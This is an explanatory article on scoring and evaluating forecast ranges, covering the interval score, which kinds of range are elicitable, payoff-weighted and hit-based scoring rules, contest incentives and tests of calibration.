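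The weighted interval score approximates the CRPS, but it is calculated from the forecast's values at fixed probabilities rather than its probabilities at fixed values. In the example, the CRPS is 7.5, and the weighted interval score using all 99 percentiles is within about 1% of that. The Global Energy Forecasting Competition of 2014 scored forecasts of those 99 percentiles in the same way, apart from a factor of two.

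The COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected predictions of deaths and hospital admissions in the United States, asked for a median and 11 central ranges, from 10% to 98%. Using those levels in the example would give a score of 6.6 instead of 7.5. Most of the difference is close to a constant factor, because the extra quantiles near the ends add little to the sum but count fully in the average. A constant factor doesn't affect comparisons between forecasters who use the same levels.

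The main alternative for whole distributions is the log score, the logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to what happened. Bracher and colleagues show how the two scores can disagree. One forecast of the number of hospital beds needed has a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of about 31, and another has a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of about 27. The hospital then needs 190 beds, far above both forecasts.

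The first forecast has a slightly better log score (−9.37 versus −9.69, where higher is better) because its wider spread gave exactly 190 a slightly higher probability. The second has a better weighted interval score (87.8 versus 103.9, where lower is better) because its quantiles were closer to 190. A hospital that prepared for the 95% quantile would have had 128 beds with the second forecast and 118 with the first, so the second was more useful here. The log score may still be the better choice if a single badly misjudged forecast would do serious harm.

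An analyst also can't calculate the log score from ranges alone without guessing how the probability is spread within each range and, more importantly, beyond the widest one.

### Which ranges can a score reward?

The central range is only one way to summarize a belief, and a client might prefer another. Statisticians call a feature of a belief elicitable if some score gives honest reports of it a better expected result than any other answer. Some familiar kinds of range are elicitable and some are not:

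| What the asker requests | Can a score reward an honest answer? |
|---|---|
| The central 90% range | Yes |
| The likeliest range of a fixed width | Yes |
| A 90% range around a midpoint the asker sets | Yes |
| A 90% range around the forecaster's own mean or median | Probably not |
| Any range with 90% probability | No |
| The shortest 90% range | Not in general |
| The lowest and highest possible values | Only with infinite penalties |

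The central range is elicitable because its ends are quantiles, and each quantile has its own proper score. The interval score is the sum of two such scores, one for each end. Many other sums would also work, since each end can have its own weight and scale, such as a logarithmic scale.

Brehmer and Gneiting show that only the interval score meets two natural requirements. The first is symmetry, meaning that reflecting both the range and the truth around zero leaves the score unchanged. The second is that adding the same constant to every number also leaves it unchanged, so a temperature forecast gets the same score in Celsius and in kelvins. One can still multiply the interval score by a constant or add an amount that depends only on the outcome, but neither changes which answer is best.

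The second requirement can be replaced by requiring the score to be smooth and to grow in proportion to the units, so that switching from metres to centimetres multiplies it by 100. Symmetry again leaves only the interval score. The logarithmic version meets neither requirement because it depends on ratios, which change when a constant is added but not when the units change. An asker who cares about ratios therefore has a good reason to use it, but the ordinary interval score is the natural choice for most other purposes.

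When forecasting small counts, several ranges can have the same expected score. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that a town will close no bridges next year, a 40% chance that it will close one, a 40% chance of two and a 10% chance of three. Asked for an 80% central range, she can answer 1–2, 0–2, 1–3 or 0–3. All four have an expected interval score of exactly 3, although their chances of containing the truth vary from 80% to 100%. Telling her to choose the shortest doesn't help, because no proper score for the central range can enforce that instruction.

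A courier who gives customers a two-hour delivery window needs a range of fixed width, and should choose the window in which the parcel is most likely to arrive. Giving one point for a hit and none for a miss rewards that choice, and Brehmer and Gneiting prove that essentially no other score does. But the window doesn't show how sure the courier is, since one who is 95% sure and one who is 30% sure might both say "two to four o'clock".

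People also like to give a best guess "plus or minus" some amount. This is easy to score if the asker sets the midpoint. For example, the answer to "How far from 10,000 could sales be, with 90% probability?" is a quantile of the distance from 10,000. Scoring is harder if the forecaster also chooses the midpoint. Fissler, Frongillo and colleagues (2019) show in *Forecast Evaluation of Quantiles, Prediction Intervals, and other Set-Valued Functionals* that, under fairly general conditions, no score with a smooth expected value rewards an honest mean or median together with the distance that gives a 90% range around it. They conjecture that no score does in general. Asking for the median and two quantiles avoids the problem.

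### Why "any 90% range" can't be scored

People often ask for "a 90% range" without saying how much of the remaining 10% should lie below the range and how much above it. No score can reward every honest answer to that request without also rewarding some dishonest ones.

A forecaster is estimating the cost of repairing a bridge. An inspection tomorrow will show whether the bridge has rust, and she thinks there is a 50% chance that it does. The last column of the table is therefore the average of the other two.

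| Cost in millions of dollars | If there is rust | If there is no rust | Before the inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | 5% | 15% | 10% |
| 10 to 20 | 85% | 75% | 80% |
| 20 to 30 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| **Chance that 0 to 20 contains the cost** | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| **Chance that 10 to 30 contains the cost** | 95% | 85% | 90% |

Suppose some score rewarded any range with exactly 90% probability. Whether or not there is rust, 0 to 20 must then have a better expected score than 10 to 30, because in both cases only 0 to 20 holds 90%.

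Before the inspection, each range's expected score is the average of its expected scores in the two cases, so 0 to 20 must do better here too. But both ranges now hold exactly 90% of the probability, so the score should treat them as equally good. This contradiction means that no such score exists.

Asking for "at least 90%" doesn't help. Both ranges would then be correct if there is rust and should tie, but 0 to 20 would still score better if there is none. So 0 to 20 would score better on average, even though both answers are correct before the inspection.

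Fissler and colleagues found one way around the problem, which is to reward a forecaster for reporting the whole set of ranges with at least 90% probability. She could report this set by drawing a curve that shows, for every possible lower end, the smallest upper end that makes the range probable enough. They also prove that, under mild conditions, if a score can reward reporting the full set of correct answers about a feature of a belief, no score can reward reporting any single one of them. Few people would want to draw such a curve, so in practice the asker should say that the range must be central.

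### Why the shortest range fails

Asking for the shortest 90% range seems better defined, since there is usually only one correct answer, and it appeals to anyone who wants a precise forecast. Askanazi and colleagues looked for a suitable score in 2018, found that the popular candidates failed, and suspected that none might exist. Brehmer and Gneiting then proved that none exists for many realistic kinds of belief.

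Their argument also uses an average of two beliefs. Here is one of their examples, with a parcel added. On a normal day, the courier thinks the parcel has a 90% chance of arriving during the first day and a 10% chance of arriving between the end of day two and the end of day five. If the sorting machine breaks down, the courier splits the 90% equally between the first and second days. Within each period, all times are equally likely.

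The shortest 90% range is the first day alone if the machine works, and the first two days if it breaks. If the courier thinks there is a 1% chance of a breakdown, the chance of arrival on the first day falls to 89.55%. The 0.45% needed to reach 90% is spread over the whole of the second day, so the shortest range has to cover both days. It would still have to cover both if the chance of a breakdown were one in a million.

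Expected scores can't jump like that. Suppose the one-day range is better by one point when the machine works, and the two-day range is better by one point when it breaks. With a 1% chance of a breakdown, the two-day range is the honest answer, but the one-day range's expected score is still better by 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98 points. Changing the size of the two advantages only changes the breakdown probability at which the ranges tie. Honesty would require a tie at zero, which is impossible because the one-day range must be strictly better when the machine can't break.

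The result depends on which beliefs the score has to handle. If every belief had a single peak and were symmetric around it, the shortest range would also be the central range, and the interval score would reward it. Brehmer and Gneiting's proofs cover beliefs about counts with a single most likely value, and families of continuous beliefs that include some with gaps (stretches of values with no probability). They left open whether a score could reward the shortest range for beliefs that give every value some probability, such as mixtures of normal curves. Fissler and colleagues left a similar case open, but expect that no such score exists. They also show that allowing infinite penalties doesn't produce a score that rewards the shortest range. *A review of predictive uncertainty estimation with machine learning* (2022) lists the shortest range as not elicitable.

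Under the interval score, a forecaster will usually score worse by reporting her shortest range than by reporting her central range. For the first editor's novel, the shortest range's expected score is about 8% worse. Anyone who collects ranges from several people should tell them which kind to give, or some will lose points for giving the wrong kind.

### Hard bounds

Scoring a pair of hard bounds as a 100% range makes the penalty rate infinite. The rate is 2/α, and α approaches zero as the stated level approaches 100%. The rate is 200 for a 99% range and 2,000 for a 99.9% range.

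Any finite penalty rewards reporting a quantile instead of a hard bound. Suppose a candidate's final total must be between 31,000 and 41,000 votes, and a forecaster's belief about it is close to a normal curve with a mean of about 36,000 and a standard deviation of 500.

| Penalty per vote outside the range | Range with the best expected score |
|---|---|
| 20 | 35,178 to 36,822 |
| 2,000 | 34,355 to 37,645 |
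| 2,000,000 | 33,554 to 38,446 |

Even with a penalty of two million points per vote, she does best by giving limits more than 2,500 votes inside the hard bounds. Values beyond her limits are possible, but she considers them so unlikely that widening the range to include them would worsen her expected score.

A different kind of finite score can't solve this. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, prove that the upper end of a distribution, the lowest value that the forecaster is certain the truth won't exceed, is not elicitable. The reason is the same as for the parcel. Suppose one belief stops at 100 and another at 200. Any mixture of the two stops at 200, even if the second belief gets a weight of one in a billion, but a finite expected score changes only gradually with that weight.

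Asking further questions doesn't help either. Brehmer and Strokorb show that under mild conditions no finite number of well-behaved elicitable features determines the upper end of a distribution. Some other features that are not elicitable by themselves can be worked out from ones that are, as the variance can from the mean and the mean of the squares.

Infinite penalties do make the ends elicitable. Fissler and colleagues construct a score that is infinite if the truth falls outside the range and otherwise increases with the range's width, measured on a scale that levels off for very large values. A forecaster then has to include every value she considers possible, and gains by leaving out the rest. They describe this as a narrow success because it works only if infinite expected scores are allowed.

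An infinite penalty is of little practical use, because a forecaster who misses once has an infinite average forever, however good her other answers are. Organisers tend to cap such penalties. The FluSight challenge, a US government contest in flu forecasting, cut off the log score at −10, and Bracher and colleagues point out that the cap made the score improper.

Scoring whole distributions doesn't solve the problem, because a proper score barely changes when a forecast gets the ends of the distribution wrong. Suppose the true value is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and the honest forecast has an expected CRPS of 16.7. A second forecaster mixes in a 0.1% chance that the value comes from an even spread between 0 and 1,000. Her upper end is ten times too high, but her expected score is worse by only 0.0003. Brehmer and Strokorb prove that every proper score with finite expected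 values has this weakness. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) lists it among the limits of using such scores to evaluate prediction software, and adds that judging forecasts of rare events can take very large samples even when a suitable score exists.

It is better to judge a hard bound by the argument behind it, which anyone can check without a score. Someone who needs both kinds of limit can ask for the hard bounds with their reasons, and separately for a 90% or 98% central range to score.

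## Scores weighted by payoffs, prizes and costs

The interval score penalises a metre of error equally wherever it occurs, but the harm a real error does usually depends on where it occurs. The term "payoff weighting" refers to two different practices. One weights errors in proportion to the harm they do, and the honest range can still be the best answer. The other gives a prize whenever the range contains the truth, usually minus a penalty for width, and tends to reward dishonest ranges.

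### One bound with unequal costs

Suppose a canteen manager has to order tomorrow's lunches. Each leftover meal costs the canteen $2, and each meal it is short by costs $6. Her belief about demand follows a normal curve with a mean of 200 and a standard deviation of 20.

A shortage costs three times as much as a surplus, as it did for the publisher's print run, so her best order is again her 75% quantile, about 213 meals. Its expected cost is $51, compared with $64 for the median and $59 for her 90% quantile.

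The best quantile is the cost of a shortage divided by the sum of the shortage and surplus costs, here 6/(6 + 2) = 0.75. Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so costs of $3 and $1 would lead to the same order.

The quantile score has the same form. *Better bootstrap t confidence intervals for the mean* explains that, for a 75% quantile, the penalty is 0.75 for each unit by which the outcome exceeds the report and 0.25 for each unit by which it falls short. The canteen's costs are eight times these penalties. If the manager hires a forecaster and deducts a fixed share of those costs from the fee, the forecaster does best by reporting an honest 75% quantile.

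### Weights and scales for a whole range

A central 90% range combines two problems of this kind. Its upper end is the best answer when the penalty for being one unit too low is 19 times the penalty for being one unit too high, and its lower end is the best answer when that ratio is reversed. The interval score adds the two penalties.

A designer can adjust each end separately. In the general family that Brehmer and Gneiting describe, each end has its own weight, w, and its own increasing transformation of the scale, g. For the upper end u of a 90% range and a true value y, the penalty is:

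- w × 0.05 × (g(u) − g(y)), if the truth is at or below u
- w × 0.95 × (g(y) − g(u)), if the truth is above u

The same penalty applies at the lower end, with the direction reversed. Apart from technical exceptions, every score that strictly rewards reporting the central range is equivalent to one in this family.

The weight controls how much each end counts in a comparison. Suppose a town wants forecasts of a river's highest level and cares mostly about the upper end. One forecaster has an average penalty of 3 on lower ends and 1 on upper ends, while a second has 1 and 2. With equal weights, the second forecaster wins with a total penalty of 3 against 4. If the upper end counts five times as much, the first wins with 8 against 11. Neither gains by changing her ranges, because the weight multiplies both charges for that end.

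The transformation g controls which parts of the scale count most. If the river overflows its banks at 4 metres and each further centimetre does ten times as much damage, g can rise ten times as fast above 4 metres. A forecaster whose upper end is 4.5 metres when the river reaches 5 then receives ten times the penalty of one whose upper end is 3 when the river reaches 3.5. The penalty for setting the upper end too high also grows tenfold there, so the best upper end is still the 95% quantile. If g were flat over some stretch of the scale, forecasters would have no reason to be careful there.

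In the extreme case, g jumps at a single threshold, such as 4 metres. The penalty is 0.95 if the upper end was below 4 metres and the river floods by rising above that level, 0.05 if the upper end was above 4 but the river stays lower, and zero otherwise. These penalties suit an official who puts out sandbags whenever the upper end exceeds 4 metres, and for whom an unprotected flood is 19 times as bad as wasted sandbags. Brehmer and Gneiting prove that every symmetric score in the family is a weighted mixture of pairs of such threshold scores. The interval score gives every threshold the same weight, but a designer who knows which thresholds affect decisions can give those more weight.

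Changing the penalty for a miss while keeping the penalty for width fixed changes the best range to report. In the formula given by Askanazi and colleagues, if the penalty is λ<sub>l</sub> for each unit the outcome falls below the range, λ<sub>u</sub> for each unit above it, and 1 for each unit of width, the best ends are the 1/λ<sub>l</sub> and 1 − 1/λ<sub>u</sub> quantiles. With penalties of about 11 below and 100 above, the best range is therefore a 90% range with 9% of the probability below it and 1% above. Asking for such a range is reasonable as long as the forecaster knows that it isn't a central range.

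Weighting a whole question by its outcome is a mistake. Suppose the town multiplies a forecaster's score by ten if the river tops 4 metres, because floods matter more. If she thinks there is a 3% chance of that, she should act as if levels above 4 metres were ten times as likely relative to the rest. Her best upper end then moves from her 95% quantile to her 99.4% quantile. The town can avoid this by putting the extra weight into the transformation, where it applies to overstated and understated levels alike.

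### A prize for a hit

Many people's first idea for scoring a range is to pay for a hit and charge for width. Suppose a forecaster earns 1 point if her range contains the truth and loses 0.1 points per unit of width either way. If her belief follows a normal curve, her best range depends on its standard deviation:

| Standard deviation | Width of her best range | Chance that it contains the truth | Expected points |
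|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 | 90% | 0.57 |
| 2 | 4.7 | 76% | 0.29 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 55% | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

She should widen her range as long as each extra unit adds more than 10 percentage points to her chance of a hit. With a standard deviation of 1, she should stop when the range contains 90% of the probability. With a standard deviation of 4, even the most likely unit adds slightly less than 10 points, so her best range is a single point.

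So the less she knows, the lower the hit rate the rule rewards. As the standard deviation rises, her best range widens until the standard deviation reaches about 2.4, then narrows even though she is becoming less certain. By Askanazi and colleagues' calculation, a single point scores better than her honest 90% range once the standard deviation passes about 2.7. At a standard deviation of 4, the honest range would lose her 0.42 points on average.

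Casella, Hwang and Robert (1993), in *A Paradox in Decision-Theoretic Interval Estimation*, examined the same problem for estimating the mean of normal data whose spread is unknown. Under such a rule, a statistician can do better than the textbook interval by reporting a single point whenever the sample is scattered enough. According to *Better bootstrap t confidence intervals for the mean*, James Berger had pointed out this paradox.

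Rice, Lumley and Szpiro (2008), in *Trading Bias for Precision*, trace the paradox to the rule's penalty for width, which can grow without limit while the reward for a hit can't. They also object that the rule treats all misses alike, which makes little sense in science, where getting closer to the truth is usually worth something. It makes more sense for a drug licence or a court verdict, where only the yes-or-no decision counts.

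### Attempts to repair the prize

Casella and colleagues proposed limiting the penalty for width. Askanazi and colleagues discuss one version, in which the penalty is width/(width + λ) and so never reaches 1. If λ is 10, the first unit of width adds about as much to the penalty as before, but each further unit adds less than the last. A forecaster with a standard deviation of 4 now does best with a range that has a 95% chance of containing the truth, instead of a single point.

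The collapse no longer occurs, but the rule still doesn't reward any particular stated level. The best range has a 96% chance of a hit when the standard deviation is 1, 94% when it is 3 and 97% when it is 10. An organiser who wanted 90% ranges would have to adjust λ to each forecaster's uncertainty, which the range was supposed to reveal.

Schlag and van der Weele (2015) use a rule that pays only if the range contains the truth (a hit), and pays less for wider ranges. In its simplest version, a hit on a scale from 0 to 100 earns 1 minus the fraction of the scale that the range covers. A forecaster whose beliefs are centered on the middle of the scale, with a standard deviation of 5, does best with a range that is about 95% likely to contain the truth. One who thinks every value equally likely does best by covering half the scale, with a 50% chance of a hit. The rule gives nobody a reason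 to report a single point, but forecasters who know less still have a lower hit rate.

*Note on a paradox in decision-theoretic interval estimation* (Kabaila, 2012) shows that dividing the width by the standard deviation removes the paradox. For a normal belief, a penalty of about 0.103 points per standard deviation of width makes a 90% range the best choice, however uncertain the forecaster is. This works when the standard deviation is given as part of the problem. In practice, the forecaster's uncertainty is private, and if she had to report it, she could exaggerate it to reduce the penalty.

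Kabaila does not recommend the rule for wider use, because he considers a weighted sum a poor way to combine criteria as different as expected width and hit rate. He prefers to set a minimum hit rate and then minimize expected width. That is good advice for choosing a statistical method whose hit rate one can calculate, but it doesn't help an organiser compare people who all fall short of the minimum.

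Penalizing the logarithm of width is worse. The logarithm falls without limit as the width approaches zero, so a forecaster can earn an unlimited reward by giving a single point. The logarithmic interval score avoids this by penalizing the logarithm of the top divided by the bottom, which is zero for a single point and never negative.

Rice and colleagues describe another score that depends on distance. It adds two terms. The first is γ times half the range's width, and the second is the squared distance between the truth and the middle of the range, divided by half the width. The best answer is the forecaster's mean plus or minus her standard deviation divided by √γ, so she can honestly report a best guess with a margin on either side. If γ is about 0.37 and her belief is a normal distribution, this is a 90% range.

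For other beliefs, this score can give absurd results. The first editor's best range for her novel's sales would run from about −82,000 to 135,000 copies. That range has a 97% chance of containing the truth, but sales can't be negative. A forecaster can avoid negative numbers by working with the logarithm of sales, but the best range then depends on the choice of scale, a problem that quantiles don't have.

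### The Estimathon

The trading firm Jane Street runs a contest called the Estimathon, which scores hits in an unusual way. Harvard's *Open Estimathon* (2021) quotes the firm describing it as a mixture of "trivia, game theory, and mathematical thinking". Teams have 30 minutes to give ranges for 13 quantities. Examples in UC San Diego's *Jane Street Estimathon Monday January 30th* (2023) include how many stop signs there are in New York City and how many Social Security numbers are prime.

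UCLA's *Estimathon* (2024), a handout for a version of the contest, gives the scoring formula. A team starts with 10 points, and each range that contains the answer adds its top divided by its bottom, rounded down. The total then doubles once for every question the team missed or left blank. The lowest score wins.

score = (10 + sum of the rounded-down ratios) × 2^(number missed)

A team that gave exact answers to all 13 questions would score 23, and one that missed them all would score 81,920.

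Suppose a team has 12 answers right, and their ratios plus the initial 10 add up to 40. It has three options for the last question:

| Last answer | Score if it contains the truth | Score if it doesn't | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10 times the bottom, 90% likely to be right | 50 | 80 | 53 |
| Top twice the bottom, 50% likely to be right | 42 | 80 | 61 |
| Blank | – | 80 | 80 |

The wide range is the best choice here. More generally, if the bracket in the formula equals B before the last answer, a range with ratio r and probability p of a hit has an expected score of 2B − p(B − r). The team should therefore choose the range that makes p(B − r) as large as possible. If r is greater than B, the team does better to leave the question blank.

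The best width depends on B, and so on how wide the team's other correct ranges are. Suppose the team's belief about the last answer follows a normal curve on a log scale, and its 90% range has a ratio of 10:

| Bracket from the other 12 answers | Best ratio for the last range | Chance that it contains the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 22, the lowest possible | Just under 6 | 80% |
| 40 | Just under 8 | 86% |
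| 200 | Just under 16 | 95% |

The ratios stop just short of a whole number because they are rounded down, so a range with a ratio of 7.99 gets no larger a penalty than one with a ratio of 7.

A team with a large bracket has more to lose from doubling it, so it should give a wider range than other teams, even if it knows just as much about the question. In a real contest, the team can only guess at B because it doesn't know which of its earlier answers are right. The rules don't specify a confidence level, so a wide or narrow range isn't dishonest, but a team's hit rate is little evidence of its calibration.

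Mark (2024) prints the formula's ratio upside down, as the bottom of the range divided by the top, in *Estimathon*, a handout for another version of the contest. That ratio rounds down to 0 for every range except a single number, for which it is 1. Wide ranges would then carry no penalty, and a team could win by answering every question with "one-billionth to a googol". The ratio is the right way up in the source file of another version of Mark's handout.

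### Points that trainees can understand

Honest scores can confuse the people who receive them. Greenberg (2018), in *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training*, describes the scores behind *Calibrate Your Judgment*, an online programme in which people answer thousands of practice questions and get points immediately after each one. User tests turned up several problems with the ordinary and logarithmic interval scores:

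- A trainee can lose points when her range contains the truth, or gain them when it doesn't.
- A very wide range, which is how she would admit that she has no idea, loses a huge number of points.
- She gets the same points whether the truth is in the middle of her range or at its edge.
- One terrible answer can wipe out everything she has earned.

Greenberg also suspects that people learn faster when they can tell at a glance whether an answer was good, because a reward works best when it comes within seconds.

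For questions with a right or wrong answer, Greenberg found a score that rewards honesty and is easy to read. It is the log score minus what a random guess would have earned given the same outcome. On a true/false question, a forecaster who says 50% gets zero, while one who says 99% gains 10 points if she is right and loses 57.3 if she is wrong. The subtraction preserves the incentive to answer honestly because the amount subtracted depends only on the outcome, not on her answer.

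The same trick can't fix the scores for ranges. Greenberg noticed that the general formula uses the same scale for width and for misses, so a designer can't reduce the penalty for very wide ranges without also reducing it for large misses. Gneiting and Raftery, who published the formula, did not know whether it covered every score that rewards honest forecasts, and Greenberg thought it would be a shame if it did. Brehmer and Gneiting's account of this family of scores suggests that it essentially does.

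Greenberg therefore gave up honesty and designed two new rules. The Distance rule is for quantities such as dates, where the trainee already knows the rough size of the answer. It measures everything in units of 100, so a range of 50 years has a width s of 0.5. The points are:

- 10 × (4ab/s²) × 1/(1 + s), if the truth is inside the range, at distances a and b from its two ends
- −(2/α) × d − s × d/(1 + d), if the truth is a distance d outside it

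The factor 4ab/s² is 1 in the middle of the range and 0 at either end. The factor 1/(1 + s) shrinks the points for a hit towards zero as the range widens. Before applying the formula, the programme moves each end outward by 0.4, so a truth exactly at the edge still earns points. It also limits the loss to 57.3 points, the same as the largest loss on a true/false question.

Suppose a trainee gives 1900 to 1950 as her 90% range for the date of an event. She earns 6.6 points if it happened in 1925 and 4.3 if it happened in 1910, and loses 4.0 if it happened in 1970.

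The Order of Magnitude rule applies the same formula to logarithms, for quantities such as the number of stars in a galaxy. One unit is a factor of 100. The programme lowers the bottom of the range by 40% and raises the top by 40%, so it scores a range of 10 to 100 as 6 to 140. A trainee who gives a range of 10 to 100 still gets about half a point if the answer is 130, although 130 is outside her range.

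Greenberg acknowledges that neither rule is proper, and the distortion is large. Suppose the trainee's belief about a date follows a normal curve with a standard deviation of 10 years. Her honest 90% range is 33 years wide and scores about 5.2 points on average under the Distance rule. A range about 50 years wide, which is 99% likely to contain the date, scores 5.6. She gains by widening her range because the rule gives fewer points when the date falls near an edge.

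The stated level hardly affects her highest-scoring answer. At a stated level of 50%, the honest range is 13 years wide and earns about 3 points, but the range about 50 years wide still earns about 5.6. A trainee who learned to maximize her points would give almost the same range at every level, which is one of the habits that calibration training should correct.

Trainees may never discover this, and the programme also shows them how often their answers are right at each level of confidence. Someone whose "90% ranges" contained the truth 99% of the time could notice the mismatch from that feedback. But Greenberg bases his argument for the rules on users' reactions, and he doesn't report a comparison of how well calibrated people are after training with each kind of score.

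A smaller change, with less of a drawback, would fix one of the complaints. Askanazi and colleagues mention a rule by Schmalensee (1976) that adds a penalty to the interval score, proportional to the distance between the truth and the middle of the range. Trainees would then score better when the truth was near the middle, as they expect. The honest central range would still be the best answer for anyone with a symmetric belief, because its middle is also her median. For a lopsided belief the two differ, so the best range would be a compromise between the honest range and one centered on the median.

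### When only first place counts

Even a proper score stops rewarding honesty if the only prize goes to whoever has the best total. A contestant then wants the best chance of finishing first, which can require a different answer from the one with the best expected score.

Suppose a forecaster has one question left in a contest that uses the interval score. She is behind and can win only by scoring 20 or less on it. The organisers ask for a 90% range, and her belief is a normal distribution with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. Her honest range is 32.9 wide, so she would score at least 32.9 and be certain to lose. If she answers 90 to 110 instead, she has a 68% chance of winning.

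The second forecaster is ahead and will win if she scores 60 or less. With her honest range, she has a 7.5% chance of losing the contest because the truth falls too far outside it. If she answers 70 to 130, that chance drops to 0.3%. Someone who checked the calibration of these two answers would conclude that one forecaster was overconfident and the other too cautious, although they hold the same belief.

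Research on such contests has mostly concerned probabilities of yes/no events. Lichtendahl and Winkler showed in 2007 that forecasters who want to finish first report more extreme probabilities than they believe. This lowers their expected score but makes their actual score more variable, which helps those who would otherwise be unlikely to win.

*Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) proves that a contest can reward forecasters for misreporting their probabilities even when it has many questions, contrary to what many people have assumed. In the paper's example, one forecaster knows the true probability of every event and the others know nothing, so they answer about 50% each time. The informed forecaster improves her chance of winning by moving her answers halfway towards theirs, so she should say 70% for events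 she knows are 90% likely.

Under the Brier score, someone who answers 50% has a penalty of 0.25 on every question. If the informed forecaster answers 90%, her average penalty stays below 0.25 as long as fewer than 30% of the likely events fail to happen. If she answers 70%, it stays below 0.25 as long as fewer than 40% fail to happen.

Hedging gains her little because she was almost certain to win anyway. With 32 questions and rivals who always answer 50%, it cuts her chance of losing from about 1 in 1,200 to about 1 in 180,000. Hedging might change the winner, but an organiser should worry more that the best forecaster's published probabilities would be wrong by 20 percentage points.

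Monroe and colleagues also found conditions under which two contestants stay close to honest. Both must think they have a chance of winning and be unsure enough of what the other will report and how the events will turn out. These conditions are more likely to hold in a contest with a moderate number of questions, because the better forecaster takes the lead over a long one. The proof covers forecasts given as probabilities but does not cover ranges.

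An organiser who wants honest ranges can pay each forecaster a fixed fee minus an amount proportional to her own interval score. Her pay then doesn't depend on her rivals' scores, and if she cares only about her average pay, she has no reason to gamble or to protect a lead.

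## Measuring whether ranges are calibrated

A forecaster's hit rate on a short test is weak evidence of whether her ranges are calibrated. Suppose her "90% ranges" contain the truth only 80% of the time. On 20 questions, she will get 18 or more right about 21% of the time and look calibrated. A forecaster whose 90% ranges are calibrated will get 17 or fewer right about 32% of the time and look overconfident.

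### How long a test has to be

The standard error of a hit rate measures how much the rate typically differs from its long-run value by chance. With n independent questions and a long-run hit rate of p, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n).

| Questions | Standard error for calibrated 90% ranges | Chance that a forecaster whose true rate is 80% gets at least 90% right |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6.7 points | 21% |
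| 50 | 4.2 points | 5% |
| 200 | 2.1 points | 0.01% |

Fifty questions are usually enough to detect a gap of ten points, but detecting a gap of three or four takes several hundred. The formula also assumes that the questions are unrelated. If ten of them depend on the price of oil, one surprise in the oil market can cause ten misses, so the ten questions provide little more evidence than one would.

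Bank supervisors have faced this problem with a year of daily data. *Methods for Evaluating Value-at-Risk Estimates* (Lopez, 1998) describes rules that took effect in the United States in January 1998. Banks with large trading businesses estimate their value at risk, the loss they should exceed on only 1% of days, and supervisors count the days out of 250 trading days when the actual loss was larger. Up to four such days put the bank's model in a green zone. Five to nine put it in a yellow zone, where the multiplier that sets the bank's required capital rises in steps from its minimum of three. Ten or more put it in the red zone, where the multiplier reaches four.

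A bank with an accurate model should exceed its limit on an average of 2.5 days a year. If these days are independent, it will have five or more in about 11% of years and be penalised for bad luck. A bank that exceeds its limit on 2% of days, twice as often as it claims, will stay in the green zone in about 44% of years. A stricter cut-off would catch more bad models but also penalise more banks with good ones.

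### A perfect hit rate with useless ranges

Dorst described a trick in which a forecaster asked for ten 90% ranges gives nine enormous ones and one so narrow that it is sure to miss. Her hit rate is 90%, the same as a calibrated expert's, so nobody could detect the trick from hit rates alone, even with unlimited data.

Few people would do this on purpose, but milder versions happen by accident when ranges are too wide for some questions and too narrow for others. Askanazi and colleagues describe the general test, which is that nothing the forecaster knew at the time should help predict which ranges will miss. If something does, she could have used it to set better ranges.

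A forecaster always knows the width of her ranges in advance, so an analyst can sort them by width and compare hit rates. For the forecaster with nine enormous ranges, the rate is 100% for the wide ones and zero for the narrow one. In a subtler case, 100 ranges might have a hit rate of 90% overall, but 80% for the narrower half and 100% for the wider half. The standard error of the difference is about six points for a calibrated forecaster, so a 20-point gap is unlikely to be chance. She should widen her narrow ranges and could probably tighten her wide ones. If the questions use different units, the analyst needs a comparable measure of width, such as the top of the range divided by the bottom.

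A central 90% range should also miss equally often on each side. Out of 200 such ranges, about ten true values should fall below and ten above. If two fall below and 18 above, the hit rate is still 90%, but a split that lopsided would occur by chance only about once in 2,500 tries. This forecaster should shift her ranges up rather than widen them.

Checking ranges at several confidence levels shows whether the forecast distribution has the right shape. If 50% ranges contain the truth half the time but 90% ranges contain it only 80% of the time, the forecaster judges ordinary errors well and underestimates how often large ones occur. In Budescu and Du's study, investors gave 90% ranges that were too narrow and 50% ranges that were too wide. They would have looked calibrated if the study had asked only for 70% ranges.

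### Do misses come in clusters?

When forecasts are made repeatedly over time, misses can cluster. A forecaster who gives the same range every week may have the right hit rate over ten years but miss week after week in a crisis. Christoffersen (1998), in *Evaluating interval forecasts*, objected that most earlier work tested only the overall hit rate and implicitly assumed that forecast errors were equally variable at all times, even when this was clearly false.

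Christoffersen's test checks both whether the hit rate matches the stated level and whether a miss is more or less likely right after another miss than after a hit. Each check produces a statistic that grows as the data depart from what a good forecaster would produce, and the test adds the two statistics.

Suppose a forecaster gives 200 weekly 90% ranges and misses 20 times. The first statistic is zero because her hit rate is exactly 90%. If her misses were independent, about two of the 20 should come directly after another miss. Six do, so her miss rate is 30% after a miss and about 8% after a hit. This makes the second statistic about 7.2, which is also the total. A good forecaster's total would exceed 6.0 only about 5% of the time, so these ranges fail the test.

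The joint test needs a lot of data. Lopez simulated 250-day records for a portfolio whose volatility changed over time, then tested a risk model that kept volatility fixed at the correct average. A test of the hit rate alone rejected this model in 21% of the simulations, and the joint test rejected it in 25%.

It also compares only neighbouring periods. Clements and Taylor (2003), in *Evaluating interval forecasts of high-frequency financial data*, found it unsuitable when volatility follows a regular cycle, as it can within a trading day. For example, misses at every morning's opening would be predictable but not adjacent. They proposed a modified version and a regression-based alternative.

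Forecasts that look several periods ahead can miss in clusters without being flawed. If a forecaster makes a four-week-ahead forecast every week, consecutive forecasts share three weeks of events. One surprise can therefore cause four misses in a row, even if each range was the best anyone could have given.

### Where the truth falls in the forecast

If a forecaster gives a whole distribution, an analyst can check every probability level at once. For each outcome, the analyst looks up the probability that the forecast gave to that value or anything lower, which is called the probability integral transform, or PIT. The PIT is 0.5 if the outcome equals the forecast's median and 0.95 if it equals the 95% quantile.

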